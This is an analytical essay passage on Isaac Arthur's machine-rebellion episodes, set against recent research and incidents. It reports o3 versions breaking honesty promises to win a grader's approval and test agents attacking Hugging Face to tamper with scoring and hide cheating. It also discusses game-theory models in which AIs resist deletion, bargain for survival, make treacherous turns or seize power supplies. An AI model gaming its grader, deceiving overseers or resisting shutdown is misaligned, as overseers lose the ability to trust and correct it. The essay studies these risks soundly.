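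Arthur's own examples don't fit his ranking very well. Asimov's robots, the *Babylon 5* weapon and the edited *Elysium* system all go wrong because of rules that somebody wrote. Even his paperclip maximizer gets its goal from its designers and learns only the methods. A system that also learns its goal, which is closer to how developers build AI now, can learn the wrong one. Copying a human is risky too, because the copy would have familiar motives, and Arthur began the episode by reminding listeners how often people with such motives rebel.

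Today's language models are mostly self-taught, but they learn from human writing, so they also somewhat resemble a copied mind. That mixture is directly relevant to what Arthur expects of a machine's character.

### Knowing ethics and being bound by it

Arthur has never understood why people assume a superintelligence would be cold. Human emotions have a biological origin, he says, but so do human minds, and he expects any high intelligence to develop something like emotions. Those emotions might be close to ours if its makers modeled it on us. He also expects a machine that taught itself to take the lazy path and study what humans already know. He sees no reason why it would learn astronomy and math but skip philosophy, ethics and poetry, which it might find "just as fascinating".

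Arthur was right about the learning. Developers took the lazy path of training models on human text, and the models picked up ethics and poetry along with astronomy. Dwarkesh Patel observed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, that GPT-4 understands human values and doesn't seem like a paperclip maximizer. This removes one old worry, that a machine might do harm because it didn't know what people cared about.

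It is much harder to tell whether models find any of it fascinating. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, describes emails that machine consciousness researchers have begun to receive, apparently from AI agents offering "first hand" insights. Some recipients think human pranksters may have written them. Others think they are genuine, but AI consciousness is a common topic in science fiction and internet discussions, so models trained on that writing might well drift toward it. A model may therefore have absorbed its interest in the subject, or its shows of emotion, from people, and both are weak evidence that it feels anything.

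The larger gap in Arthur's reasoning is that it overlooks the difference between understanding a value and holding it, which follows from the orthogonality thesis. A con artist can understand trust very well without valuing it. Someone who holds a value will also give up other things for its sake, and GPT-4's fluency doesn't show that it would do so.

### Models that aim at the grader

An experiment can test whether a model holds certain values or only understands them by making those values compete with another goal the model may have. Reward seeking is a good goal to test. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trying to do what its developers intend and one seeking the grader's approval will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

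Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used training to instill the beliefs because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

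The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

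The same thing happened with trivial choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

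These results don't describe the o3 that the public used, and the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. But the results are good evidence against relying on a model's knowledge of ethics. The late version could tell what its developers wanted, but it still pursued the grader's approval, as the paperclip maker pursues paperclips.

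Højmark and colleagues worry about what such a model would do without a grader to please, and they suggest that in the extreme it might try to seize the grading process. In a similar case the same month, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing began working together, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that they did so mainly to learn how to tamper with the test's scoring and hide their cheating. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

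One agent cited "huge ethical risks" as a reason not to do further damage, but carried on with the intrusion. Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* likens the agents to the paperclip maximizer because they went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The comparison is only partly fair, because a paperclip maximizer never finishes, whereas an agent can finish by passing its test. But at least some agents believed the task was impossible, so they had nothing to gain by keeping to the rules. In that position, even a machine with a modest goal gains by breaking them.

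### What skeptics make of it

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the public debate has become "a real clown show". In Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), an interview from October, he says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He wants people to focus on obvious, near-term risks. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he thinks agents are different.

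Kaplan is probably right about the machine with a grievance, but neither a mining robot seeking gold nor an agent trying to pass a test has to come alive or resent anyone to kill for its goal. His Persuasion essay, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, challenges the wider scenario of runaway AI, which he says everyone knows because it is a persistent trope of science fiction. That familiarity may explain why people believe in the scenario, but the goal-payoff calculation doesn't depend on where they heard of it.

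A reader commenting at Persuasion agreed with Kaplan that intelligence doesn't necessarily produce an independent will, an urge to survive or a desire to dominate. Bostrom could accept most of that, since he argues that an AI would try to survive because it has a goal, not because it is intelligent. The main disagreement is over whether developers will build systems that pursue their goals persistently enough for this to matter. The reader also warned that AI with no will of its own could do catastrophic harm if a state, army or police force used it, which is very close to Arthur's inverted *Elysium*.

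Other skeptics object to how people described the Hugging Face incident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. When Patel described the agents as having formed "civilizations", critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and lax security. They had a point about responsibility, but while poor security explains why the agents could attack another company, it doesn't explain why they tried.

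Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as the agents in that incident did, and a true rogue that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Both would count as machine rebellion in Arthur's wide sense, but only the rogue would be hard to switch off.

### Arthur's later episodes

*The Paperclip Maximizer* (Arthur and Warburton, 2019) returns to the subject and presents the machine as an example of instrumental convergence, an idea Arthur had used in 2017 without naming it. Naming it brings him closer to the standard argument. It also makes his earlier contrast less comforting, because a machine whose goal is survival and one whose goal is making paperclips may do many of the same things.

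In his episode of October 16, 2025, *AI Alignment*, Arthur asks whether anyone can build an AI that truly serves humanity, with chapters on approaches to alignment and on its global and political dimensions. This extends his 2017 view more than it changes it. In 2017 he had already described robots that serve humanity in a way hardly anyone would want, by confining people for their own safety, but only after a long discussion of a machine whose main goal is its own survival.

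To serve people well, a machine needs some understanding of what they want. Such understanding might have saved the people in *Babylon 5*, whose weapon couldn't tell its makers from their enemies. It would help less with the late version of o3, which understood the promise it was breaking.

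## Trade, freedom and servitude

Arthur thinks a superintelligence that wants to live has a better option than nuclear war, which probably wouldn't work. In *Machine rebellion*, he suggests that it could invent something very valuable and offer it to its makers in exchange for its survival, or even its independence. His example is a set of encrypted blueprints for a fusion reactor, which delete themselves unless the machine sends the right code every microsecond, so nobody could switch the machine off and keep the plans.

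Arthur argues that although people might refuse the offer or find a way to take the plans, a machine that tries to bargain is much less likely to end up dead or worse than one that tries to murder everybody. He doesn't believe the saying that violence is the last resort of the incompetent, because he thinks violence is often a logical option. But he says it is very rarely the first one and usually becomes necessary only after many serious blunders, and he doesn't see why a superintelligence would make them.

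The machine could also go into exile, or study people so well and become so likable that they trusted it and set it free. If its motives were truly inhuman, it might make very strange demands. Arthur imagines it withholding a technology until people build it a tongue with taste buds and bring it a dessert cart, or until they kneel and put it in touch with God.

The reactor deal has a weakness that Arthur doesn't discuss. If the machine decrypts the plans first, its makers no longer need it and can delete it, but if they free it first, it no longer has a reason to decrypt them. Encryption protects the plans from theft but doesn't make either side keep its word. Exile has a similar problem, because a machine that can never have too many supplies could come back stronger, and people would have to trust it not to. The two sides could therefore fail to make a deal even if both preferred one to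 a fight.

### Why both sides would strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, analyzes this failure as a game between humans and AIs. It focuses on moderately powerful AIs, which could win or lose a fight with humans. People can switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one may not need a deal.

Under current law, an AI is property, and its owner may delete it at will. The owner will often want to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has reason to resist, as Omohundro argued. Police and governments would take the owner's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

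In the game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The AI attacks if it does anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

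The result depends on the order of the numbers rather than their exact values, and that order assumes that a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a milder game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape, so it is a good test of a remedy but not a forecast of war.

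Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects humans to delete it. Arthur's Skynet might still fear a fate worse than death, but a machine that cares only about its goal would fear little except failing at it.

### Why a promise of safety isn't enough

An obvious solution is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it or change its goals without its consent. Salib and Goldstein model this as a right that protects the AI from the worst treatment but still lets humans make it work for them. When humans exploit the AI and it obeys, it now gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

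This peace depends on the exploitation. If humans became kinder and let the AI pursue its own goal, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them. This result should be uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that kindness alone will prevent a revolt, though it follows from assuming that the AI doesn't care about people or return their kindness.

It is also fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. That isn't enough for humans both to give the AI more than 1,000, so that it obeys, and to keep more than 3,000, so that exploiting it is worthwhile.

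The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep the promise. Keeping it costs them money, and if they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to break the promise while they can still win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the wars that established powers have started against rising ones.

### Many small trades

They themselves propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have such rights, although they aren't human and have their own goals.

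A contract not to attack would be worthless, because whoever broke it successfully would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing power, which it could use however it liked. In the model, each side gets 3 from an honest exchange. Without a contract, a side that cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither side trades. With a contract, the victim can sue, and the cheat ends up with 2.

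This would fix Arthur's reactor deal. The machine could sell its plans in installments, with each payment enforceable in court, so neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once.

A surprise attack earns 5,000 but ends the game, whereas trade can continue. At 3 per exchange, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade then yields more than any other strategy. Mutual attack remains possible, because each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could also reduce this risk by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

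The calculation leaves out how much each side values the future. Including this can make an attack worth more than any number of exchanges, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, because the AI is impatient or because trade might end, even an infinite series is worth only 3,000. Trade beats an attack only if the loss is below 0.06% per exchange. At one exchange a day, that is about 20% a year, and a patient AI could easily stay below it.

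A more serious problem is that the model assigns an attacker a total of 5,000 however long it has already traded, as if the war wiped out its earlier profits. If an AI could keep those profits, it would have as much reason to attack after its ten-thousandth trade as before its first, and more if it had spent the money on becoming stronger. Such an attack would be a treacherous turn after a long period of honest trade.

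There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about people dealing with other people, who could not copy themselves or expect to become vastly more capable than their neighbors.

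### What humans could sell

Trade protects people only while they have something useful to offer the AI. They might still have something to offer even if AIs become better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on them instead, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might hire humans to maintain its servers, so that it could use all of its computing power on primes.

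This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because humans don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, hiring humans uses up energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". So an AI may be better off taking what people have even when they are willing to work for it.

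A stronger AI also has less to lose from war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. But if the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, it can expect about 90% from fighting. Any deal that leaves humans with more than about 10% is then worse for the AI than war. Peace is still possible, but it looks increasingly like extortion, and nothing stops the AI from demanding more once it grows stronger.

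Humans could make victory less attractive to an AI by threatening to destroy whatever it wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would do this automatically after an AI takeover. The idea is much like Arthur's self-deleting blueprints with the roles reversed. The system would deter an AI only if the AI couldn't disable it first.

Giving rights to an AI with a misaligned goal could also help it become independent of people. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that whether the AI could win a war matters less than whether it would gain more from winning than from continued trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it would lose almost nothing by going to war and gain nothing from trade. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their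 activities private, and they would let the law withdraw an AI's other rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous.

Such limits would help, but people would have to detect violations. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability would probably rather buy steel than steal it, since stealing would risk deletion. Legal rights would give it something to lose, but they wouldn't make it care about the people the law protects, so it would own property and also secretly break the law whenever doing both made more paperclips and the chance of getting caught was low enough.

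### Living off investments

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, makes a version of the argument in which humans don't need to work at all. In a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI podcast AXRP (episode 48), he imagined people living off land, shares and other investments while AIs did all the work. He argued that AIs would leave this property alone because taking it would make every other owner feel less safe.

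Assadi points out that everything people own in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. One reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work. He also cites Russia after the 1917 revolution, where the Bolsheviks seized almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

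Filan objected that AIs could simply distinguish those who do useful work from those who don't. Humans would be in the second group, and working AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that today's best AI will one day be obsolete but may still have savings, so it would be foolish for it to help set a rule that the useless may be robbed. Even if the best AIs never became obsolete, they might still need weaker ones, which would demand higher pay or refuse to work once they saw what had happened to humans.

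Filan then pointed out that AIs differ from the other 49 states because an AI that killed its weaker rivals could run more copies of itself on their computers, whereas conquering Alaska doesn't produce more copies of the conquerors. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so AIs facing robbery could blow up their own data center and leave nothing to steal.

The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned many wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't collect a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Robbing one group did damage trade for others, as Assadi would expect, but the Inquisition did it anyway. Assadi also compares future AIs to freed slaves.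 But slave owners had secure property for centuries while denying it to the people they owned, so AIs might likewise respect one another's property and not ours.

Assadi would not give property rights to AIs like those of early 2026. He would wait for AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. Filan wondered why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi thought a well-aligned AI would hand over most of them voluntarily, or the law could give its maker a share. Developers who can't align their AIs would have less reason to build them, which he counts as an advantage. But developers who can make an AI give up its wages can probably also make it leave people alone. Assadi accepts that there would then be much less need for his proposal, and defends it mainly as insurance in case alignment proves difficult or later generations of AIs drift away from their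 makers' goals.

### The talking toaster

In *Machine Rebellion*, Arthur says that rebellious machines might just be unhappy with their work and want to leave, perhaps after a peaceful protest. He thinks they are likely to want independence only if people give them motives like those of living things. A machine built around a task is more likely to go wrong like the paperclip maximizer. By the standard argument, though, such a machine might also want independence as a means to its task.

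A machine that wants to leave puts its owners in what Arthur calls "an ethically awkward place". Once a toaster can hold a conversation, it is hard to say how using it differs from slavery. Someone who pursues the question too strictly may try to free a pet cat because even a well-kept pet is captive. Others may defend forced labor by pointing out that children do chores and prisoners make license plates. Arthur warns that this kind of reasoning can lead to inhuman practices, and he suggests that the definition of "human" may need to expand.

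The passage is short, and Arthur offers no answer. He treats servitude as an ethical problem and doesn't present fair treatment as a way to prevent a revolt. Arthur and Guern (2020) returned to the subject just over two years later in *Coexistence of Humans & AI*, asking whether humanity can survive its creations and learn to live with them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and did much of the early work on neural networks, thinks AI already has "just as much subjective experience as we do". *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him from an interview with *The Telegraph* that October. Hinton reasoned that AI behaves differently when it is aware of being tested, and that being aware is much the same as being conscious. He therefore considers it hypocritical to give AI fewer rights than people have.

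That is a moral claim, and the evidence for it is weak. A model might recognize a test without feeling anything. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Their case for rights depends only on how an AI behaves, so it would apply to an AI that felt nothing.

Hinton also argues that safety depends on befriending AI, and that developers should make it "really care about us" or "we're toast". That could be true even if no AI is conscious. Giving AIs rights wouldn't make them care about us, since an AI can accept good treatment without caring about whoever provides it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning from a month earlier that an AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. Hinton said that AIs currently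 care mainly about achieving whatever goal they are given.

An AI that cared about people would protect them even when they had nothing left to sell, and trade can't guarantee that. But if Hinton is also right that AIs are conscious, building them to care about us brings back Arthur's awkward question, because a servant designed to love its work would never ask to leave. Hinton doesn't rely on friendship alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI.
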